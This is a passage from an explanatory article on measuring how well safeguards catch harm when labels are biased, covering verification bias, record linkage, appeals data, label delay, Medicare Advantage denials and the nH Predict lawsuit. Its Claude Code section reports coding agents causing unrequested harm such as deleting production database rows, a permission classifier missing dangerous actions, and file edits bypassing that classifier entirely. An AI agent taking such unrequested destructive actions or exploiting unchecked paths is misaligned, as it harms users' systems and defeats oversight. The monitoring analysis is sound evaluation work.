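This study covers only transactions that went ahead, because those the bank's blocking rules refused never enter the data. Its results also concern training a better model, whereas a policy comparison needs a harm rate. But an evaluator faces the same temptation to put every label in one column, and can avoid the problem by recording each label's source and calculating rates separately for each source.

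### Checking flagged cases more often than the rest

Suppose the operator in the running example now learns of harm only when an auditor examines a request. Suppose also that the auditor can tell whether a blocked request would have caused harm, as an analyst can by opening a quarantined attachment. The classifier flagged 10,000 requests, either blocking them or sending them to review, and 1,590 were harmful. The auditors check all 10,000. They also check a random sample of 1,800 (2%) of the 90,000 unflagged requests and find nine harmful ones.

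The auditors have now found 1,599 harmful requests, and the classifier had flagged 1,590 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 99.4%, but the true rate is 77.9%. This error, called verification bias, arises because auditors check flagged cases more often than unflagged ones. Most of the harmful requests that the classifier missed are among the 88,200 requests that no auditor opened.

The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed for medical tests, scales each group back up to its full size:

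corrected detection rate = F ÷ (F + M)

F is the number of flagged requests multiplied by the share of checked flagged requests that were harmful. M is the same calculation for unflagged requests. Here F is 10,000 × 1,590/10,000 = 1,590, and M is 90,000 × 9/1,800 = 450. Since the auditors checked one unflagged request in 50, each of the nine harmful requests they found represents 50. The corrected rate is 1,590 ÷ (1,590 + 450), or 77.9%.

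The same bias makes the classifier's false-alarm rate look far too high. Among the harmless requests that auditors checked, it had flagged 8,410 of 10,201, or 82%. Scaling up to all harmless requests gives an estimated 8,410 of 97,960, or 8.6%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a medical example of both errors. A scan is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and five have the disease. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 91% of disease and correctly clears 58% of healthy patients. After correction, the figures are 57% and 91%.

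The correction assumes that only the classifier's result influenced which requests the auditors checked, a condition statisticians call missing at random. A random 2% sample meets this condition, but auditors often prefer to check requests that seem odd. Suppose they chose the 1,800 unflagged requests that looked worst and found 36 harms. Multiplying by 50 would give an estimate of 1,800 missed harms and a detection rate of 47%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that selecting patients using information other than the test result also distorts a test's predictive values, which are the shares of its positive and negative results that are correct.

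Auditors must also judge correctly, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimated detection rate when harm is rare. If they wrongly called 0.5% of harmless requests harmful, they would report about 18 harms among the 1,800 unflagged requests instead of nine. The corrected detection rate would drop to about 64%, even allowing for similar mistakes among the flagged requests.

Nine cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the number of harms that such a sample would contain runs from about four to 17. Multiplying by 50 gives roughly 200 to 850 missed harms, which implies a detection rate between 65% and 89%. The operator would have to audit about 7,200 unflagged requests instead of 1,800 to halve the width of this interval. Checking more flagged requests would not help, because the auditors have already checked them all.

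Cronin and Vickers show how unstable the corrected result becomes when auditors find even fewer missed cases. In their scan example, the corrected detection rate is 77% with two missed cases, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The screening test's true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A real study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases among 435 participants and reported 100% detection after correction. One missed case would have cut that to 70%. By contrast, the results of a heart study that found 32 missed cases changed little when Cronin and Vickers altered the count to 25 or 40.

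More recent methods do not remove this weakness. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) tested two new corrections against several existing ones and found comparable results, including when disease was fairly rare. But they verified 40% of patients with negative results, a much larger share than most operators could audit. They also discarded simulated datasets in which any of the four combinations of test result and disease had no patients. This excluded those with no missed cases, where a corrected detection rate of 100% is most misleading. All the methods they compared assume that results are missing at random.

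The correction can handle more complicated safeguards. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies it to a breast-cancer test with positive, suspect and negative results, which resemble a safeguard's block, review and allow decisions. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to three screening tests given to the same people. An operator could use the same approach to compare an old classifier with a new one if auditors sample from every combination of the two classifiers' results.

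*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of the security rules that developers write for Claude Code, shows how wide the margins of error can be. Two people labelled 180 items, 60 from each of three groups defined by the classifier's output. Each labelled item stood for about 63 others in the largest group and about two in the smallest. For one of its classification tasks, the study estimated a detection rate of 67%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 87%.

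### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is a useful current case because Anthropic has published several kinds of evidence about the choice between asking the user and relying on a classifier. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before running many commands, while in auto mode a classifier decides. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default on several plans, and by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

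Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many click without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. But if only 1% of prompts were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Judging how carefully users review prompts requires knowing what share of the dangerous ones they reject.

Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do push back on some things. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rates for plans and prompts measure different kinds of disagreement. Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The rise to 97% might reflect growing fatigue or a change in which prompts users still see. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive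 sessions started with permission checks switched off.

To measure how often its classifier misses dangerous actions, Anthropic collected 52 real ones from employees' sessions. An employee had denied each action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let through 17%, or about nine. The 95% confidence interval, roughly 9% to 30%, assumes a random sample, but the set excludes dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody later noticed. This is verification bias again, and the sampling rate needed to correct it is unknown. The missing actions are probably subtler than the ones people caught, which would make the true miss rate higher than 17%, but the data are not enough to confirm that.

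The 52 actions also can't show whether the classifier is better than a person. Some are in the set because a person stopped them, so human reviewers would score well on those by construction. Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." On 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, which means it rarely interrupts routine work, but this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions occur.

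Some actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, on the grounds that users can inspect and reverse such edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. According to a summary in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) bypassed the classifier as permitted file edits, so every unsafe action among them went through. The proportion may be quite different in everyday use because the tasks were unusual, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, a miss rate measured only on actions the classifier checks leaves out any harm caused by these edits.

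Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

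This comparison is more relevant to a policy decision because it concerns harm in real work. But both rates are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may differ in how often sessions get flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto ones, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would look much better. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so a reader cannot tell which case is closer to the truth or calculate a margin of error.

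Users also chose their own mode during those months. People who turned on auto mode may have been more experienced or used it for safer tasks. Or they may have used it for long, ambitious tasks with more opportunities for harm, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Making auto mode the default doesn't remove this bias, because manual sessions now come largely from people or organisations that chose to keep manual mode. The grades are a model's judgement of what happened in a session, so they would miss any harm that appeared only later.

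### Planting commands with known answers

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran, even if approved. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier.

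The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the classifier blocked 137 commands that testers also rejected.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
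| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Planting solves the label problem because the researchers know the right answer before anyone decides. Every planted command has a label whether or not the reviewer approves it, and nobody has to wait or look for harm. The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain the gap between them. The table also allows a rough test of a third policy, in which a command needs approval from both a tester and the classifier. That policy would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

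The result is strong evidence that people clicking through prompts miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about careful engineers working on their own systems. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and someone who knows the environment is artificial has less reason to worry about a destructive command. But the testers also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which might have made them more careful than usual.

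The choice of commands matters as much as the choice of people. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user agreed to a risky action. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% figure depends heavily on those few, however many testers saw them. The study also does not report how often the classifier or the testers raised false alarms, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught all 1,053. Indiscriminate rejection is unlikely to explain the classifier's result, because its false-alarm rate on employees' actions is low, but there is no similar figure for the testers.

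Planted commands cannot show how often real danger arises either. If one prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and the study's detection rates applied, people would let through about 0.9 dangerous commands per 10,000 prompts and the classifier about 0.1. If one in 100 were dangerous, the numbers would be about 86 and 11. The classifier would miss fewer dangerous commands in both cases, but it would prevent a hundred times as much harm in the second. An operator has to estimate that amount from real traffic to weigh the benefits of the change against its drawbacks.

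The study also found some evidence of fatigue. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it did not, part of the decline could be because long sessions involved different people or tasks than short ones.

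If reviewers tire, their accuracy depends on how many cases the policy sends them. Turan simulated this using 125 labelled agent actions and a reviewer who was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then got steadily worse. Sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of actions let through 42%. As Turan acknowledges, this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation cannot show what share of actions would be best to send to real reviewers.

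The possibility still matters when estimating a new policy's effect from old verdicts. Reviewers in the running example caught 300 of the 390 harmful requests they saw, or 77%. Suppose a new policy sent the same reviewers 12,000 requests instead of 6,000, and their detection rate on the original 6,000 fell to 60%. They would then approve 156 harmful requests from that group instead of 90. An estimate that reused the old verdicts would miss the additional 66. The operator could measure the decline before adopting the policy by planting test cases at both workloads.

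## Linking later harms to the decisions that caused them

The right answer for a planted command is known in advance. A real harm usually appears later, in someone else's records, such as a dispute filed with a bank or an engineer's report of missing data, and those records rarely mention the safeguard. The running example has assumed that every harm is already matched to the right request. In practice, the operator has to do the matching, and mistakes can make the worse policy look better even when the total number of harms is correct.

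### What to record at the moment of decision

Matching depends on what the operator recorded before any harm occurred, because nobody can reconstruct most of the circumstances of a decision months later.

| What to record | Why an evaluator needs it later |
|---|---|
| A lasting case identifier | It connects a dispute or incident to the request. An AI agent's requests also need an identifier for the whole task. |
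| The inputs, exactly as the classifier received them | A new classifier has to work from the same information as the old one. |
| The risk score and policy version | A score of 0.7 may have led to a block in March and a review in April. |
| The probability of the decision taken | Off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's results from another's records, uses this number. |
| The decision first proposed and the one carried out | The difference separates the classifier's work from that of reviewers, appeals and software failures. |
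| The reviewer, if any, and the reason given | Reviewers differ in leniency, and some verdicts rest on confirmed facts while others rest on suspicion. |

The inputs should be a copy saved at the time of the decision, because live records change. Suppose a bank marks an account as compromised after a fraud. If an evaluator later tests a new classifier on the current version of that account, the classifier will appear to predict the fraud very well because the record already includes that mark.

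Under a fixed threshold, the system makes each decision with probability 1. If the operator randomly releases 5% of the requests it would otherwise block, it should record a probability of 0.05 for each released request and 0.95 for each one it still blocks.

Many logs keep only the final action. In the running example, such a log would show 94,500 allowed requests and 5,500 blocked ones, with no way to tell the reviewers' 1,500 rejections from the classifier's 4,000 blocks. In the test by Jing and colleagues, someone using such a log would have credited the AI reviewer with every correct block, including those caused by its unusable output.

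Rao and colleagues identify logging across distributed infrastructure as one obstacle to monitoring. An agent's request may pass through a model provider, a company's own software and an outside tool, each with a separate log. The identifier helps only if each system passes it on.

### Matching without a shared identifier

If a dispute carries the payment's identifier, the operator can look up the request directly. This is exact linkage, and it fails when somebody mistypes or omits the identifier. Probabilistic linkage instead weighs how well several imperfect fields agree. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969).

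For each field, the analyst estimates two probabilities. One, called m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records concern the same event. The other, called u, is the chance that it agrees when they don't. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). These figures are invented:

| Field | m | u | Odds if it agrees | Odds if it differs |
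|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | × 190 | × 0.05 |
| Exact amount | 0.90 | 0.002 | × 450 | × 0.10 |
| Date within one day | 0.80 | 0.02 | × 40 | × 0.20 |

Suppose a dispute arrives with no identifier and concerns one of the 90,000 automatically allowed requests. Before any fields are compared, the odds are 89,999 to 1 against a particular request being the right one. If the name, amount and date all agree, the odds become about 38 to 1 in favour. If the name and amount agree but the date differs, they are about 5 to 1 against, because a log that large contains many chance matches.

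Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds on these odds. The analyst links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for chosen rates of false and missed links, ranking pairs this way leaves the fewest for the clerk.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the fields agree or differ independently, but in real payments they often don't. A tenant's rent payments all share a surname and an amount, so last month's payment will match on both. An analyst who ignores this will be too confident in the wrong link.

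### A correct total made of wrong links

Linkage errors occur when an operator fails to link a harm to any decision or links it to the wrong one. Missed links lower the count of harms and false links raise it, so the two errors can cancel out. Of the 90,000 automatically allowed requests, 450 led to harm. Suppose the operator correctly links 80% of those harms, or 360, and wrongly links a harm to 0.1% of the 89,550 harmless requests, or about 90. The operator then counts the correct total of 450 harms, even though a fifth of the links are false.

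If the operator knows both error rates, it can correct the harm rate:

h = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here h is the true harm rate, r is the share of requests with a linked harm, s is the share of harmful requests that the operator links correctly, and f is the share of harmless requests that it links wrongly. In the example, (0.4995% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%) gives 0.5%, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct the results of imperfect medical tests.

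When harm is rare, a small error in f greatly changes the estimated number of harms. The same 450 links would imply 506 harms if f were actually 0.05%, but 394 if it were 0.15%.

An operator can estimate s by taking disputes that carry an identifier, hiding it, and counting how many the matching rule still links correctly. This estimate may be too high, since disputes with complete paperwork are probably easier to match. To estimate f, the operator can apply the rule to harms recorded in the weeks before each request. A request can't cause an earlier harm, so every link found this way is false. This method works if unrelated harms are about as common before a request as after it.

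Even when the total is correct, the operator's comparison between groups can be wrong. Suppose the 90,000 requests come from two equally large groups with the same harm rate, but clerks miss more of group B's harms because they spell its names inconsistently.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| True harms | 225 | 225 |
| Share of harms linked correctly | 95% | 65% |
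| Correct links | 214 | 146 |
| False links | 45 | 45 |
| Harms in the records | 259 | 191 |

The total is still 450 and the average linkage rate is still 80%, but group B appears 26% safer than group A. Correcting both groups with the average rate makes this worse, giving 267 harms for A and 183 for B. The operator has to estimate s separately for each group.

Linking harms to the wrong decisions shrinks real differences between groups, even when the error rate is the same in both. If group A had 300 harms and group B had 150, 80% of each might be linked correctly and the other 90 wrongly linked to decisions divided evenly between the groups. The records would then show 285 and 165, a ratio of about 1.7 to one instead of two to one.

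The same thing happens when an evaluator compares policies. The stricter policy would block the 2,000 highest-scored allowed requests, which caused 150 harms. With the original error rates, the records would show only 122 harms in that group and 28 too many among the other 88,000 requests. The evaluator's estimate of the harms prevented would be 19% too low, even though production labels are supposed to be sufficient for this comparison.

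### How long to wait, and which decision to count

The outcome window is the period after a decision during which a harm counts towards it. A longer window catches more slow harms but also picks up more harms with other causes. Suppose the error rates above came from a 60-day window. Extending it to 180 days might raise the share of harms linked correctly from 80% to 95%, but if unrelated harms arrive at a steady rate, it would also triple the false links. The change would add about 68 correct links and 179 false ones.

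The operator should choose the window before seeing the results and use the same one for every policy. Otherwise, a policy could look safer only because its harms had less time to appear. The operator should also handle requests whose window is still open separately, because their harms may not have appeared yet.

Several decisions can also contribute to one harm. Suppose a thief resets a customer's password, adds a new payee and then sends a payment, and the safeguard allows all three requests. If the operator links the theft only to the payment, a policy that blocked suspicious resets would appear to prevent nothing. Linking the theft to all three requests counts it three times. Assigning a third of the theft to each request corrects the total but still undervalues the policy that blocks resets, which could have prevented the whole theft.

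When comparing policies, it is better to count one prevented theft if the new policy would have blocked one or more of the steps the theft needed. This requires an identifier for the whole chain of requests and assumes that the thief would not have found another route. Two policies that block different steps may each prevent the same theft, so an operator can't add their benefits together.

### Complaints as labels

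Operators learn of many harms only because somebody complains. That person must notice the harm, know whom to tell, and expect complaining to achieve something. If 80% of the people harmed notice, half of those know whom to tell, and half of those expect a result, only 20% will complain. In the running example, 450 harms would produce 90 complaints.

Changing any of these steps changes the number of complaints. If the operator added a prominent reporting button and 75% of the people who noticed the harm now knew whom to tell, it would receive 135 complaints, 50% more than before, with no increase in harm. A manager might mistake this for a rise in harm and blame a policy introduced the same week.

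Complaints are also likely to overstate wrongful blocks compared with harmful approvals. A customer whose rent payment the bank blocks will usually find out within days. A person whose details an AI agent sends to the wrong company may never find out, or may not know that an agent was involved. An operator guided mainly by complaints will therefore tend to loosen its policy. Outcome labels have the opposite bias, towards tightening.

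### What reversals can establish

Appeals supply some of the missing labels on blocked requests because they make somebody examine the block again. Suppose users appeal 400 of the 4,000 automatic blocks and the operator overturns 320. The overturn rate is 80% of the appealed blocks, not the share of all 4,000 blocks that were wrong.

Even if every appeal ends in the right decision, the operator knows about only 320 wrongful blocks, or 8% of the total. The 3,600 blocks that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong. For N blocks, A appeals and R reversals, the share of wrongful blocks lies between

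R ÷ N and (R + N − A) ÷ N

or between 8% and 98% here. The truth in the example is 70%, because 2,800 of the 4,000 blocked requests were harmless. The 80% overturn rate happens to be fairly close, but nothing in the appeals data shows that. Fraudsters may avoid appealing, which would make the overturn rate too high. Honest customers may simply pay another way, which would make it too low.

Reversals can also be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. A user may supply a document that was missing the first time, or the operator may give in because arguing costs more than the payment. If some reversals are wrong, the true share of mistaken decisions can fall below 8%, and if some rejected appeals deserved to succeed, it can exceed 98%.

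The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions and how many decisions they reverse. The same calculation applies to those figures, with the total number of moderation decisions as N.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage in the United States is a large real example. These private plans provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people, and require advance approval for many services. The latest national figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

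If every reversal is counted as a corrected mistake, the share of denials that were wrongful lies between 9% and 98%. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required paperwork. The figures also combine full and partial reversals, so some successful appeals led to approval of only part of what the doctor had ordered.

Appeal rates range from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and overturn rates range from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A ranking of insurers by overturn rate would therefore reflect both the quality of the original decisions and differences in who appeals.

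A random sample gives much better evidence. In 2022, the inspector general's office of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported on a stratified random sample of 250 requests denied during one week in June 2019. Thirteen percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials that year.

Both figures can be right. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials, so successful appeals accounted for about 6% of all denials. If the two sources measure the same kind of mistake, the other 7 percentage points of wrongful denials were never appealed, which means about 8% of unappealed denials were wrong. In that case, people mostly appealed wrongful denials, and the overturn rate was about six times the overall error rate.

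The two sources may not measure the same thing, since new paperwork can turn a correct denial into a successful appeal. The 8% may also be too low. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but insurers still overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. If the early appeals had already included most of the mistakes, the additional ones should have succeeded less often. This is weak evidence, because the mix of services and patients may have changed. Still, reviewing 250 randomly chosen files narrowed the range more than any number of voluntary appeals could.

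### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the insurer used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care, while knowing that it had a "90% error rate". That figure appears to rest on a later allegation in the complaint, made "upon information and belief", that insurers' internal appeals or federal administrative judges reverse over 90% of denials. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, also traces the figure to the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

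The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the KFF study they cite covers a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. If both of their figures were correct for nH Predict, the share of wrongful denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible share of wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
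| Running example | 10% | 80% | 8% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Kaiser, 2024 (KFF) | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% to 99% |
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |

Even a reliable error rate for denials would not be the tool's error rate, because it would leave out every patient whose care the insurer continued to cover and include any mistakes that people made without the tool.

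UnitedHealth disputes that the tool made the decisions. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers say that only physicians deny care, that they review each case individually, and that they do not rely on nH Predict. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. Becker’s reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, described the tool as a guide for planning a patient's care and said the lawsuit "has no merit".

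UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023. If so, newer figures that seem to support the plaintiffs do not directly measure the tool's performance. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of denials, and insurers overturned 95% of the denials appealed. The overturn rate was 97% for denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict.

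Overturn rates also depend heavily on the type of care. The inspector general's companion report found rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association. Those rates are much lower than the 95% for nursing facilities, but naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, as Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. It denied only 14% of requests for nursing-facility admission. The decisions with by far the highest denial rates would therefore look the most reliable if judged by overturn rates alone.

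A tool can also influence coverage without issuing a denial. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. At each review, they either approve a longer stay or refer the case to a physician. An earlier review allows an earlier denial, so the tool could affect when coverage ends even if every physician ignored its estimate. The plaintiffs go further and allege that managers aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days and disciplined staff who deviated.

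A decision log would help settle this if it recorded, for each stay, the tool's estimate, the planned review dates, the coordinator's recommendation, and the physician's decision with its reasons. If coverage often ended on the predicted day regardless of the patient's condition, that would count against the company's account.

In February 2025, Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that remain are contract claims about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the trial may never produce an error rate. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

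The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of all the affected patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request this and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence based on the rates it files with regulators. The patients' lawyers called the request too late in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026).

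### How long the law requires operators to keep logs

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. His estate sued about a year and a half later, and the court ordered the documents more than two years after that. In a dispute like this, an operator that deletes its logs after six months would have none left to examine.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Both the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

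Providers must also carry out post-market monitoring, actively collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. They must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If harms are poorly linked to decisions, it is therefore harder to meet this legal duty as well as to compare policies.

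These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will not cover many safeguards. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list has no entry for monitors that check a coding agent's commands.

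The six-month minimum is too short for harms such as loan defaults, which can take a year or more to appear. If 30% of harms surfaced after the operator had deleted its logs, no matching method could link more than 70% of harms to the decisions that caused them. The missing harms would be the slow ones, so a policy whose harms appeared slowly would look safer than one whose harms appeared quickly. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which may well oblige such operators to keep logs for longer, but it doesn't specify how long.

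A log can also comply with the Act but be of little use for comparing policies. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. For other high-risk systems, it does not expressly require logs to include the probability of each decision or the decision first proposed.

Data-protection law discourages keeping everything indefinitely. One compromise is to delete the full inputs sooner and keep a short record of each decision for several years, containing the identifier, score, policy version, probability and final action. The operator could still link a late harm to its decision, but could not test what a new classifier would have done with the old request.

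## Allowing for outcomes that have not arrived yet

A recent request with no reported harm may still have caused some. The customer may not have read the bank statement, or the engineer may not have noticed the missing data. Label delay is the time between a decision and when its outcome becomes known. So far, every label in the running example has arrived. Suppose instead that the 450 harms among the 90,000 automatically allowed requests become known over six months, and that the operator links each one to the right request, so that delay is the only problem.

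Let h be the true harm rate, and let F(t) be the share of harms that people have reported within t days of the decision. Then

harm rate known after t days = h × F(t)

| Days since the request | F(t) | Harms known | Harm rate in the records | Harms still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 180 | 0.2% | 270 |
| 90 | 75% | about 338 | 0.375% | about 112 |
| 180 | 100% | 450 | 0.5% | 0 |

If the operator relaunched the same policy last month and compared its 30-day rate with the old 180-day rate, the system would seem 60% safer, but only because reports had less time to arrive.

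A real dashboard can be even less accurate because it mixes requests of different ages. A month after launch, the average request is 15 days old. If reports arrived at an even pace over the first 30 days, the operator would know about only 20% of the harms, and the dashboard would show 0.1%.

### Dividing by the share reported so far

If the operator knows F(t), it can divide by it. At 30 days, 0.2% ÷ 40% gives the true rate of 0.5%. For requests of different ages, the same correction is

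h = harms reported so far ÷ Σ F(tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the age of request i. The 90,000 requests at 30 days count as 36,000 fully observed ones, and 180 ÷ 36,000 is again 0.5%.

The corrected figure is less precise than one based on complete reports because each known harm counts as two and a half. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 384 to 516 harms at 30 days, compared with about 408 to 492 after 180 days. With only 4% of harms known, the operator would multiply 18 reports by 25, and the interval would run from roughly 270 to 710. These intervals assume that F(t) is known exactly.

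F(t) should be estimated from older requests whose harms have had time to appear. An estimate based on the delays of recently reported harms can be badly wrong when traffic changes. Suppose people report half of all harms in the month of the decision and half in the next month, and harms have just doubled from 100 a month to 200. This month's reports then consist of 100 harms from new requests and 50 from last month's, so 67% of them were reported in the month of the decision, when the true share is 50%. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about online advertising, where the same formula relates early purchases to eventual ones. Its histogram of recent delays is reliable only if the volume and quality of traffic stay steady.

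### When the new policy changes the delay

The correction also fails if the new policy changes how quickly harms are reported. The 2,000 high-scored requests that the stricter policy would newly block caused 150 of the 450 harms. Suppose most of those 150 are obvious thefts, and customers report 70% of them within 30 days but only 25% of the other 300. That makes 105 + 75 = 180 reports, or the usual 40% of the 450 harms.

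Under the stricter policy, only the slower 300 harms remain, and the operator knows about 75 of them after 30 days. Dividing 75 by the old 40% gives an estimate of 188 harms, so the evaluator would conclude that the policy had prevented 262 harms when it had prevented 150. The error arises because the policy removed the kind of harm that people report fast, even though people reported each kind as quickly as before.

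An evaluator can fix this by estimating F(t) separately for each kind of request. In the old records, people reported 25% of harms from lower-scored requests within 30 days. Using that rate, 75 ÷ 25% gives the correct figure of 300 harms.

That fix doesn't work if the policy changes how quickly people report harms. Suppose the operator also starts sending customers a message about every payment. Customers may then report 60% of harms within 30 days instead of 40%. With 270 early reports, the old correction would give an estimate of 675 harms, when the true number is 450. Li and colleagues note that early labels alone cannot distinguish fewer harms from slower reporting. Comparing how many reports arrive by day 15 and by day 30 under each policy can reveal a change in speed, but later reports may still differ even if the first month is identical.

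### Waiting, modelling the delay and reweighting

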